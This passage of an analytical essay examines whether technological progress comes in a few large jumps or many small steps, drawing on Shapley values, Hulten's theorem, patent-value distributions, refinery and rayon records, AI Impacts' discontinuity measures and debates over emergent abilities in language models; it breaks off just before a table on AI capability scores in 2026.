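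The last row uses the *Shapley value*, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. Each member's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. When the rule is applied to logarithms, the shares always add up to the whole, two improvements that have the same effect in every combination get the same share, and an improvement that never makes any difference gets nothing. In the kiln, the chamber alone is worth 4× and the clay alone 1.25×, and combining them adds a further factor of 2. The Shapley value splits this joint factor evenly on the log scale, so each improvement gets a further √2, or about 1.41×.

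To apply the rule, the engineers have to know the output of every combination of improvements. There are four combinations with two improvements, but 16,777,216 with all 24 changes from the logbook, which is too many for any brickworks to test by firing.

Averaging each improvement's gain over all possible orders also leaves the shares dependent on what counts as one improvement. Suppose a kiln design has three parts, and output stays at 100 until all of them are in place. Whichever part comes last brings the whole gain. Each part is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. If a patent office treats two of the parts as one invention, the remaining part's share rises from a third to a half, even though neither that part nor the kiln has changed.

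Gilfillan and his critics might therefore divide the credit for a steamboat differently even if they agreed on every fact about it, and here the verbal argument is right. But the size of the joint gain is one of those facts. The chamber and the clay together yield twice what their separate results would suggest, whatever the engineers call them, and an owner who can afford only one of them this year needs to know it. (The measured interactions among methods for training language models come in a later section.)

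### From one producer to the whole economy

Economists face the same problem on a larger scale when they ask how much a better kiln adds to national output. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, objected to the usual way of crediting growth to productivity because some of an economy's inputs are also its products. For example, a brickworks burns coal from a mine, and a builder uses the bricks. An improvement at the mine can make all three more productive.

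By Hulten's theorem, a small improvement at one producer in an efficient economy raises total output by the percentage improvement times that producer's sales as a share of GDP. The calculation doesn't require knowing who buys from whom, or how easily buyers could find a substitute. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example with a loss, in which a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive and total output falls by 2%.

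If sales shares never changed, one could multiply the logarithm of each improvement by its producer's share and add up the results. Splitting one producer's improvement into smaller ones would not change the total, which would support the third premise.

The economist David Baqaee explains in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021) why Hulten's rule is incomplete. The American electricity industry and the retailer Walmart each had sales of roughly 3% of GDP, so by the rule, a 1% loss of productivity in either would reduce the economy's output by about 0.03%. But a large loss would do more damage in electricity, because a factory without power mostly stops, while Walmart's shoppers can go to another store.

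Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to larger changes by tracking how the sales shares change. When electricity becomes scarce, buyers can't do without it, so its price rises sharply and its share of spending grows. Each further loss then does more damage than the one before. When Walmart gets worse, customers shop elsewhere and its share shrinks, so further losses matter less. Allowing for such effects almost tripled their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced output.

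The theorem also requires the economy to be efficient, and the markups that innovators charge can make it inefficient. Firms with high markups sell too little from society's point of view, so output rises if workers and capital move to them, even when no firm has improved its methods. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that better allocation across firms accounted for about half of the growth in American total factor productivity between 1997 and 2014. All the new methods from those years would therefore account for only about half of that growth, however finely one divided them.

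### Two tasks that need each other

Two tasks at the brickworks show how Hulten's rule goes wrong for large improvements. Suppose a batch of bricks takes an hour of molding and an hour of stacking, and the workers can do either job. If molding becomes four times as productive, molding takes 15 minutes and the batch takes 75 minutes instead of 120. Output rises by a factor of 120/75, or 1.6. If both tasks instead become twice as productive, each takes 30 minutes, the batch takes 60 minutes, and output doubles.

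In both cases the improvements to the tasks multiply to 4 (4 × 1 or 2 × 2), so an accountant who only multiplies the factors will find no difference between them. Output differs because the times add up, which makes it the *harmonic mean* of the two productivities:

output = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Here a and b are the productivities of molding and stacking, each starting at 1. Other workplaces would follow other rules:

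| How the tasks combine | One task 4× as productive | Both tasks 2× as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.5 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2 |
| The slower task sets the pace | 1 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean would apply if two separate sheds each made complete bricks, since the better shed would gain by itself. The bottom row would apply if the molders couldn't stack and the stackers couldn't mold, because extra molded bricks would pile up. Baqaee likewise notes that the effect of a shock depends heavily on how quickly workers and other resources can move between sectors.

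With the geometric mean, the square root of a × b, a fourfold gain in one task has the same effect as a doubling in both. Each task's share of costs stays at one half however its productivity changes, so Hulten's rule is accurate even for large changes. The third premise holds fully in this economy, and recording only the product of all the gains loses no information.

For the harmonic mean, Hulten's rule works well if the improvement is small. When molding gets 10% faster, the rule predicts a rise in output of about 5%, and the true figure is 4.8%. For the fourfold improvement, applying molding's initial share of one half to the logarithm of 4 predicts a doubling. This is well above the actual factor of 1.6 because molding's share of the working time falls from a half to a fifth (15 minutes out of 75). A simple version of Baqaee and Farhi's correction uses the average of the old and new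 shares, 0.35, and gives 4^0.35, or about 1.62.

The errors aren't symmetrical. If molding became four times slower, a batch would take five hours and output would fall to 0.4 of its old level, while the uncorrected rule predicts 0.5. Baqaee and Farhi found the same pattern in a model of the American economy, where interactions between sectors amplified bad shocks and dampened good ones.

The gradualist can try to defend the premise by counting the fourfold improvement as two doublings, so that both histories consist of two small improvements. The first doubling of molding speed cuts the time for a batch from 120 minutes to 90, and the second cuts it to 75. If the second doubling had gone to stacking instead, the time would have fallen from 90 minutes to 60. The second doubling therefore raises output by 20% when it goes to molding and by 50% when it goes to stacking. How gains are spread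 across tasks is a fact about the brickworks, or the economy, and doesn't depend on how we describe the improvements.

Complementary tasks also limit how much one improvement can raise output. Even if molding took no time, stacking would still take an hour, so output could only double. The limit can be high, though. If a product needed ten equally long tasks and nine of them became instantaneous, output would rise tenfold. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a more general formula with a parameter for how severe such bottlenecks are. It finds that automating most tasks could bring a very large one-time gain even when the bottlenecks are substantial.

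### When the tasks are research

Research may work in the same way. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every research task is essential. In Clancy's simplified version, technology advances in equal steps, and each step takes twice as much work on every task as the one before. The number of human researchers grows by 0.7% a year. Machines also take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest. The labor available for each human task therefore grows by about 3% a year and doubles about every 23 years, so each step takes about 23 years.

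Each step takes 23 years whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%, because the work can't move on until people finish their part. If machines do all the tasks, Clancy supposes that each step allows ten times as many robot researchers, while the next step needs only twice as much work, so every step takes a fifth as long as the one before. Automating the last task might look like no larger an improvement than automating any of the others, but it would turn steady growth into accelerating growth.

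Clancy's result depends on the assumption that no task can replace another. If researchers could make as many discoveries with fewer experiments and more data analysis, machines that only analyzed data might speed up research almost as much as machines that did everything. But he thinks many research tasks probably are bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the question for AI research itself, where human labor or computing power for experiments could become the bottleneck, depending on how well other inputs can substitute for them. Answering it would require finding out how much research slows down when one of these inputs is scarce and the others are plentiful.

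## Whether a few improvements account for most of the gain

The second engineer's logbook lists 24 improvements of equal size, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is unlike most real records. In a real factory, one change might double output while a dozen others each save a little coal. Once people have agreed on a list of improvements, they can measure its concentration, the share of the total gain that comes from the largest few. According to the verbal argument, this number is worthless because anyone can draw up a different list.

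### Heavy tails

The tallest person in a town of 1,000 accounts for hardly more than a thousandth of the town's combined height, but the richest may own a fifth of its wealth. Statisticians say that wealth has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values become rare only slowly as one looks higher. The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution:

N = k × V^(−α)

Here N is the number of improvements worth at least V, and k depends on how long the list is. The *tail exponent* α (alpha) determines how quickly N falls as V rises, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Doubling V divides N by 2^α, so half as many improvements are worth at least twice as much if the exponent is 1, and a quarter as many if it is 2.

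The formula also gives the size of each improvement on an idealized ranked list. N equals r for the improvement at rank r, so its size is proportional to r^(−1/α). The table applies this to lists of 1,000 and one million improvements, with sizes on a logarithmic scale so that they can be added.

| Tail exponent | Size of the 100th, if the largest is 1 | Share of the largest | Share of the top ten | Share of the top ten in a million |
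|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.6% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 13% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 61% | 94% | 94% |

With an exponent of 2, the ten largest improvements account for a shrinking share of the total gain as the list grows, but with an exponent of 0.5 their share stays at 94% even if the list becomes a thousand times as long.

A theorem in probability explains the difference. Suppose the sizes of the improvements are positive, independent and drawn from the same distribution. As the number of improvements grows, the largest one's share of the sum goes to zero with probability 1 if and only if the distribution has a finite mean. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if its exponent is above 1.

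Comparing growth rates shows why. With an exponent of 2, the sum of n improvements grows in proportion to n, while the largest grows only like the square root of n. With an exponent of 0.5, the largest and the sum both grow like n², and the sum is on average only about twice the largest. An exponent of exactly 1 is the borderline case, where the largest improvement's share of the total usually shrinks, very slowly, but however long the list gets, an improvement will occasionally arrive that is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

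No improvement to a real kiln can save more coal than the kiln burns, so an infinite mean is an idealization. But a limit that no improvement has come close to has little effect on how unequal the savings have been so far.

### Merging and splitting

Changing what counts as one improvement doesn't always change the tail exponent. Suppose we take the list for exponent 1, group its 1,000 improvements at random into fives, and count each group as one improvement. The ten largest improvements will probably fall into ten different groups, each with four others that are mostly tiny. The top ten groups then hold about 42% of the total, compared with 39% for the top ten improvements. The tail exponent stays the same because, when the tail is heavy, a very large group is nearly always that large because it contains one very large improvement.

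Splitting every improvement into ten equal parts is harmless too. There are now 10,000 items, and the top 1% of them still hold 39%. (The top ten *items* hold only 13%, since they are all pieces of the largest improvement, so percentages of the list are safer than fixed numbers when the unit may change.)

But if the clerk splits only the large improvements, cutting each of the 99 largest into equal pieces no bigger than the hundredth largest makes 572 pieces. The total gain is unchanged, but the top ten items now account for 1.3% of it instead of 39%. The heavy tail has disappeared because no item on the list is now bigger than the hundredth largest improvement.

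The verbal argument divides the new kiln's improvement into 10% steps but leaves the drier clay's undivided. If every large improvement is divided into small ones, any record will contain only small improvements, so the result gives no information about brickmaking.

Splitting a large item can still be right. If the works ran for a year with the new flue but the old chamber, and the flue saved coal by itself, then "the new kiln" was a name for two improvements and the clerk should list both. The clerk should also check whether any of the small entries combine several improvements. But an indivisible change shouldn't be split. Dividing the logarithm of its gain by 24 doesn't make it 24 improvements, because no brickworks ever ran with only part of the change in place.

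There is also the statistical objection that the theorem assumes the items are independent, which the pieces of one invention aren't, because a factory without the invention gets none of them.

### What patents, drugs and companies earn

The best evidence on concentration is financial. In *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compiled eight data sets on what innovations earned. Two cover inventions from Germany and the United States whose owners applied for German patents in 1977 and paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep each patent until it expired in 1995. Researchers valued these inventions through surveys and interviews. The other sets cover university royalties, profits from new drugs, and the value of young technology companies. The exponents in the table describe roughly the most valuable quarter of each set.

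| What counts as one item | Number | Share of the top tenth | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, German origin | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patent, US origin | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Bundle of patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Bundle licensed by six US universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startup with venture capital, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
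| Technology company after its stock market launch | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drug, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drug, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

If all items were equal, the top tenth would hold 10% of the total. Only the drugs have exponents above 1. For everything else, the average may never converge as the sample grows, and Scherer and colleagues warn that an investor can't count on reducing risk by buying a larger portfolio.

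The unit of counting seems to matter, but in the opposite direction from the one that would support the verbal argument. Patents, the narrowest unit in the table, show the most concentration. Drugs show the least, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug, as Scherer and colleagues suggest. Counting more finely divided the valuable products, but it also added many patents of little value. The comparison is loose, since the sets differ in much besides their unit. The drug figures also assume the same profit margin on every drug, which would understate the concentration if the best sellers had higher margins.

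The patent figures leave out every patent whose owner stopped paying the fees. Most of those were presumably worth little, so the top tenth of *all* patents would probably account for an even larger share of the total value.

Statisticians disagree about the shape of the far tail. In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997) fitted three kinds of curve to the high-value German patents. The best fit was the log-normal, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. In *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, Scherer (1996) had also found that royalties, drug profits and startup returns were closer to log-normal than to Pareto. This matters in principle because a log-normal distribution always has a finite mean, so the largest item's share of the total shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows.

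The difference between a log-normal and a Pareto distribution matters less for lists of ordinary length. If a log-normal distribution's top tenth holds 88% of the total, the largest of 1,000 items would hold roughly a tenth. Its share would fall below 1% only in a list of around a million. Scherer and colleagues also found in a simulation that Pareto values stop looking Pareto when neighboring patents raise or lower each other's value, so interactions between inventions could make one distribution look like the other.

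Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, use methods designed for extreme values. They agree that the distributions look log-normal overall but argue that the tails are heavier than log-normal. For financial returns, including Harvard's licence income and owners' valuations of Dutch and British patents, they estimate a tail exponent of about 0.6 to 1 and conclude that even the mean may not exist. For the number of citations a patent receives from later patents, they find exponents of 3 to 5.

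On an idealized list of 1,000 inventions, the top ten hold about 3% of the total with an exponent of 4 and about 61% with an exponent of 0.8. So a few inventions could make up most of the total in the accounts even though the citation record shows the same inventions as nearly equal.

Neither record measures how much an invention improved performance. A patent on a 1% saving in a product that everyone buys can earn more than a patent on a tenfold saving in a product that few people buy. The patent studies therefore show that rewards are highly concentrated, which suggests but doesn't prove that gains in performance are too.

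### Winners made of small steps

The companies in the table were young American technology firms that sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. Scherer and colleagues imagined putting $1,000 into each of 110 of them. By the end of 1995 the portfolio was worth $534,580. Three companies, Adobe Systems, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for $207,675 of that, or 39%.

None of the three needed a single large jump to get there. Share values followed roughly a random walk from month to month, and the concentration built up gradually. For the companies that survived, together with Microsoft, the exponent in the top quarter stood at 1.25 in 1987. By 1991 it had dropped to 0.95, and by 1995 it was down to 0.72.

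The French engineer Robert Gibrat described the process in 1931. If a value V is multiplied each month by a random factor, its logarithm is a sum of random terms:

ln V(final) = ln V(start) + ln ε₁ + ln ε₂ + … + ln ε(T)

Here ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the monthly factors, and T is the number of months. A sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve, so V tends towards a log-normal distribution. If the factors typically move a company's value up or down by about 15% a month and favor no company, the top tenth of companies will hold about 61% of the total value after nine years, close to the 62% in the table.

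Share prices support the argument that the distinction is only a way of speaking. A historian who counts companies says that a few of them produced most of the gain, while one who counts months says that the gain came in thousands of small movements, and both have read the same prices correctly.

But chance over a few stages isn't enough to produce such inequality. Scherer and colleagues also simulated projects that had to pass three successive hurdles: technical success, a commercial launch and an adequate profit. They used success rates from earlier research on 16 firms (57%, 65% and 74%) and gave every project the same potential profit. The top tenth then earned only 23.8% of the total. Their most detailed simulations suggest that some innovators probably had much more profitable opportunities than others from the start.

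### Oil refineries

Refinery records come closer to measuring performance. Crude oil contains large molecules that are worth little as car fuel, and *cracking* splits them into smaller ones that make good gasoline. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) covers the nine cracking processes that succeeded commercially from 1913 onwards. Enos divided the history of each into an alpha phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a beta phase, in which refiners improved the process until a better one replaced it.

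Enos gives detailed figures for four of the processes. In the Burton process of 1913, workers had to shut down the equipment every day or so to clean it. The Tube and Tank process ran continuously. The French inventor Eugene Houdry's process used a catalyst, a substance that promotes the reaction. Fluid Catalytic Cracking, which a group of companies developed to get around Houdry's patents, kept the catalyst as a moving powder.

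Over the whole period, the labor needed for a given amount of transport fuel fell by a factor of 140 and the fuel burned in refining by a factor of about 13. Enos's figures for each stage give the log shares below. A factor below 1 means the new process at first needed more of the input than the old one.

| Change | Labor: factor saved | Log share | Fuel: factor saved | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
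| Improving Burton, 1913–22 | 6.2 | 37% | 1.9 | 24% |
| Replacing it with Tube and Tank, 1922 | 0.74 | −6% | 1.2 | 8% |
| Improving Tube and Tank, 1922–38 | 2.8 | 21% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Replacing it with Houdry, 1938 | 0.94 | −1% | 3.1 | 44% |
| From Houdry to the first Fluid plant, 1938–42 | 5.9 | 36% | 0.44 | −32% |
| Improving Fluid, 1942–55 | 2.0 | 14% | 3.0 | 43% |

For labor, the three periods of improvement account for about 72% of the gain, and the first two replacements caused slight losses. Enos concludes that improving a process matters as much economically as introducing it, and that refiners appear to save more by improving a process than by replacing it. *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years* likewise takes his figures to mean that the gains between major innovations are at least as large as the immediate gains from those innovations.

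The fuel figures are less clear-cut. Houdry's process cut the fuel requirement to less than a third in one step, a bigger saving than refiners had made in 16 years of improving Tube and Tank. Someone who cared mainly about fuel could call this a large single improvement, although refiners then gave up much of the saving in the first Fluid plant in exchange for using far less labor.

Enos's figures also don't show that the later improvements were numerous and small. He compares phases without listing the size of each change within them, so a single change could account for most of the improvement in the Burton process between 1913 and 1922. The beta phase also includes savings from building bigger plants, some of which didn't come from better methods. And Enos chose all nine processes because they had succeeded.

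It is also hard to assign credit for gains that depend on several improvements together. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* notes that the Fluid process was no more profitable than its rivals in 1942 and realized its potential only through fifty years of improvements, none of which matched the genius of the original idea. If a historian credits each step with the gain made when it was introduced, the original idea gets almost none of the credit, even though the later improvements depended on it. If the historian instead credits each process with the gains from everything refiners later did to it, the record becomes four large improvements.

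A historian may assign credit either way, but a refiner in 1942 had to decide whether to build a Fluid plant that was no better than existing plants. The right choice depended on how much more the new process could be improved than the old one, which is a fact about chemistry and engineering.

### Rayon

The chemical company Du Pont gave the economist Samuel Hollander access to detailed cost records covering thirty years at several of its rayon plants. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) used them to separate the effects of technical change from those of larger scale. He found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the rise in productivity. About 80% of the reduction in unit costs came from the cumulative effect of minor technical changes.

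This is the clearest support for "many small improvements" in any of these studies, because it concerns the cost of making a product rather than what a patent earned. The study counted technical changes from the baseline of a plant that already made rayon, so it excludes the invention of rayon itself.

Even when minor changes supply most of the savings, a few major ones can still supply a disproportionate share. Suppose that a plant made 205 changes, of which five major ones supplied 20% of the savings and 200 minor ones supplied 80%. The major changes, about a fortieth of the list, each supplied 4% of the savings on average, compared with 0.4% for each minor one. The minor changes could also vary widely in how much they saved.

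### Hanson's case for small innovations

Hanson argues that research on innovation clearly favors the gradual view. He says most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, including in computer science and AI, though he allows exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. This seems to contradict the patent studies, in which the most valuable tenth of the items often accounts for more than four fifths of the value.

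Part of the conflict comes from the words "most" and "few". With an exponent of 1, the top ten of 1,000 improvements account for 39% of the gain. Hanson could truthfully say that most of the gain came from the other 990, and an opponent could truthfully reply that 24 improvements supplied half of it, though they agreed about the size of every improvement. With an exponent of 0.5, the top ten account for 94%, and Hanson's description would be wrong however it was worded.

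Patent studies also leave out the improvements in operating skill that Enos counted in his beta phase, because workers rarely patent a better way of running a plant. If such changes contributed as much value as all the patents did, the top tenth of patents would hold 44% of the combined value instead of 88%. Judging by the plants Hollander studied, the unpatented part could be large. So a small share of patents could earn most of the rewards from patenting even if small changes account for most of the fall in a particular product's cost.

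Hanson also claims that AI is no lumpier than other fields. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go by playing, without human knowledge of the game, and surpassed earlier programs. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of the whole distribution of advances, just as one large earthquake hardly changes what we believe about earthquakes in general, though two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

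He is right about the inference, but earthquakes are an awkward comparison for a gradualist. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy but is only about ten times rarer. The distribution of energy therefore has a tail exponent of about two thirds, which means the largest few earthquakes release most of the energy. Someone with an accurate and unchanging view of that distribution can still expect the next very large earthquake to release more energy than decades of small ones.

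Hanson proposed testing this by counting citations. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most disciplines show nearly the same distribution, which is roughly log-normal. He expects recent research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, to follow it too. If advances in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its most cited papers should have a larger lead over the rest than the most cited papers in other fields have.

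The test is weaker than it looks, because papers that already have many citations attract more of them, whatever the size of the advance they report. This could produce a similar curve in every field. Hanson himself noted a related objection that his opponents could raise, which is that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field. The curve would then look the same whether the top advance was twice as large as the next or a thousand times as large. He thought this unlikely and said he would want clear evidence for it. Silverberg and Verspagen's results don't establish that citations follow rank, but they show that citations can be far more evenly spread than value. Hanson later suggested comparing patent values across fields, which would be a better test, though it would still measure earnings.

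*Lumpiness* raises the more basic objection that citations are very uneven in every field, so ordinary lumpiness may be enough for one team to pull far ahead. Showing that AI resembles other fields would then reassure only people who already knew what other fields are like. If the gains in a typical field had an exponent of 0.8, in the middle of the range that Silverberg and Verspagen found for financial returns, the largest of 1,000 advances would supply about a quarter of the total, so AI could owe that much to a single discovery and still be typical.

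## Whether a sudden jump belongs to the technology or to the measure

A discovery that accounts for a quarter of a field's progress might deliver it in a week or over thirty years. Penicillin transformed the treatment of bacterial infections, but American deaths from syphilis show no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. In 1918 the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, fired shells about 25 miles high, 227 years ahead of the earlier trend in altitude, though it was a poor weapon with a small payload. Both cases come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical records that the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020 to help judge whether AI is likely to advance in a leap. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody had a reason to build one. If so,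 the altitude record jumped without much change in what gunmakers knew how to do.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts uses the word *discontinuity* for abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation, and gives its size as the number of years by which the progress came early. On a straight-line trend, the calculation is

years early = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

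Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. At the earlier rate, the rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the new value came 95 years ahead of the trend. If the trend grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation works with logarithms.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate lets us compare ships with explosives, which have no other unit in common. But the result depends as much on how slow the earlier progress was as on how big the jump was. The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of 1957, crossed distances about 35 times as fast as the best aircraft on AI Impacts' list, which makes it roughly 500 years early. The Eiffel Tower was less than twice as tall as the Washington Monument, yet it comes out about 10,000 years early, because builders had barely raised the height record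 since the pyramids. The tower was only 54 years early when compared with structures still standing at the time, because that record had been rising faster.

AI Impacts looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, such as the cotton gin and the printing press, then found data on them. It examined 38 trends in 21 areas and counted any jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It called a jump large if it reached a hundred years. It called a jump *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation.

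| | All jumps of ten years or more | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

AI Impacts didn't choose its trends at random, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It found a large, robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, but this doesn't mean that about a third of all technologies have one. The bound is also loose because the data for some trends cover only a short period and may miss jumps outside it.

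As with patents, the result depends on what is counted. One event can produce jumps in several records, so there are more jumps than events. The share of progress that came from large, robust jumps depends less on the count. It averages 14% across all the trends and 38% across those with at least one such jump. Even in records chosen because they were likely to contain jumps, most of the progress came in other ways.

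### The Great Eastern

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared her with the Royal Navy's largest warships. She was around 400 years ahead of either a linear or an exponential trend in ship size. On an exponential trend, a fivefold increase over 400 years corresponds to growth of about 0.4% a year.

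The warships had been growing faster and faster, however, and their record looks more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a certain date. On that reading the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on whether one measures her cargo capacity or her weight. The simplest hyperbola shows why the number falls so far:

size = constant / years left before the date

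Suppose the trend predicts ships of every size within 12 years. A ship five times as large as expected now is due when a fifth of that time, or 2.4 years, remains, so it is 9.6 years early. A ship a hundred times as large would be 11.9 years early, and no ship could be more than 12 years early. Grace says the real figures couldn't have been much bigger for the same reason.

The two naval records together contain 17 jumps of ten years or more under linear or exponential trends and none under the hyperbola, which counts in the hyperbola's favor. But a curve chosen after seeing the data should fit it well, and this one implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. According to Grace, it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* on many measures. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

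Those forty years are another measure of how early she was, one that needs no extrapolation. Other builders caught up in that time, so their ships must have grown by about 4% a year, ten times the rate behind the figure of 400. Nobody could have known this when she was launched, so it doesn't help in judging how surprised people should have been then.

All three calculations use the same weight and date for the ship, but they rest on different claims about how large ships would have been without her. Such a claim can be wrong, and the hyperbola did give wrong sizes for the 1870s. The dispute over whether the jump was 400 years or 12 is therefore a factual one about ships, even though both sides can accept the same description of this one.

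Some jumps appear under almost any choice of trend. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from around half that of TNT to around twice it. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times TNT's power. By these rough figures, the bomb came about 5,600 years early if explosives had been improving by a constant percentage, and about three million years early if they had been improving by a constant amount. AI Impacts estimates about 7,000 years. A hyperbola could fit the data, but only if it happened to rise steeply in 1945.

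### Different measures of the same event

The bomb looks less sudden if we measure the cost of an explosion. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, though its evidence is weak. A general who has to fit a weapon into one aircraft cares about power per tonne, while a finance ministry may care more about power per dollar.

Whether the first transatlantic telegraph cable was a sudden jump depends on the length of the message. Until 1858, the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message between New York and London. The cable, which worked for about a month, could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a message of 140 characters, the measure AI Impacts chose, this was over 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so AI Impacts would have found no jump if it had chosen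 a longer text, such as a newspaper.

Measures of AI diverge in the same way. Anson Ho contrasts how well language models predict text with how much text they can take in at once. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho dates the jump in the second measure to the introduction of FlashAttention, a faster way of carrying out a central step in the Transformer. Someone who wants to put a whole book into a model has good reason to call that jump sudden, but it wouldn't show up in the first measure.

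A longer dispute concerns *emergent abilities*, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models scored close to zero through several large increases in training computation and then improved sharply. Here progress is plotted against computation instead of time, but the question is still whether the jump belongs to the technology or to the measure.

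Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring rule. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting a ten-digit answer right is p^10:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
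| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in the left column appears in the right column as no progress followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps they examined became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules.

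Partial credit doesn't remove every leap. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then began to improve, even when the scoring was continuous. There is also a practical objection to calling the leap a mirage, because someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs every digit to be right. For that person, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant measure and the leap in it is real. Schaeffer and colleagues did show that a leap in the score needn't come from a leap inside the model, and that partial credit might have given advance warning of it.

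### Where the bar is set

Even after researchers settle on a measure, they have to choose a level of performance. They often study progress in training methods by measuring how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed score falls. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. Ho reports that when Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) varied the target score, the time it took for the required computation to halve changed by as much as a factor of ten. Suppose this time is six months for one target and five years for another. A new method that cuts the computation to a quarter for both targets halves it twice, which is one year of progress at the usual rate for the first target and ten years for the second. Subtracting the time since the last improvement gives how early the method arrived.

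Erdil and Besiroglu tried to avoid choosing a target by fitting a single statistical model to all the scores. This in effect averages over the possible targets, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular relation between computation and performance. Ho thinks that relation is unlikely to be exactly right.

In a more recent case, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best AI models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire at its easiest setting to winning over 90% of runs. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. A chart of win rates at the easiest setting would show a sudden jump, most of which has yet to happen at the hardest.

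### How wide the field is

Some forecasters argue that progress is smooth in crowded fields because many people are looking for improvements and find the easy ones early. Big jumps should then come mainly from fields that few people work in. But one can usually find such a field after the fact. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on aeroplanes, but many were working on flight, if that includes balloons and airships. Someone defending the rule can count aeroplanes as a separate field. To make the rule testable, its defenders have to define the fields before a jump happens.

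Progress is generally jumpier when measured over a narrower field, because a broader measure averages a jump in one part with the other parts. Suppose a field consists of 100 equally important subfields and one of them improves tenfold overnight. If the performance of the whole field is the geometric mean of its parts, it rises by only 2.3% (10^(1/100) is about 1.023).

This smoothing is weaker when a few subfields matter far more than the rest, as a few patents did in the records of earnings. Nuclear weapons were one of many military technologies, so an average that weighted them all equally would have risen modestly in 1945, while an average weighted by the ability to destroy cities would have risen enormously. How broadly to define the field and how to weight its parts are therefore also choices about the measure, and some can suit a person's purpose better than others.

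### AI models in the autumn of 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the years measure can be tried on recent progress. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

The trend in the table is the line Epoch AI fitted to record scores up to June 2026. Each lead is the gap between a score and the line, divided by 14 to give years and then converted to weeks.

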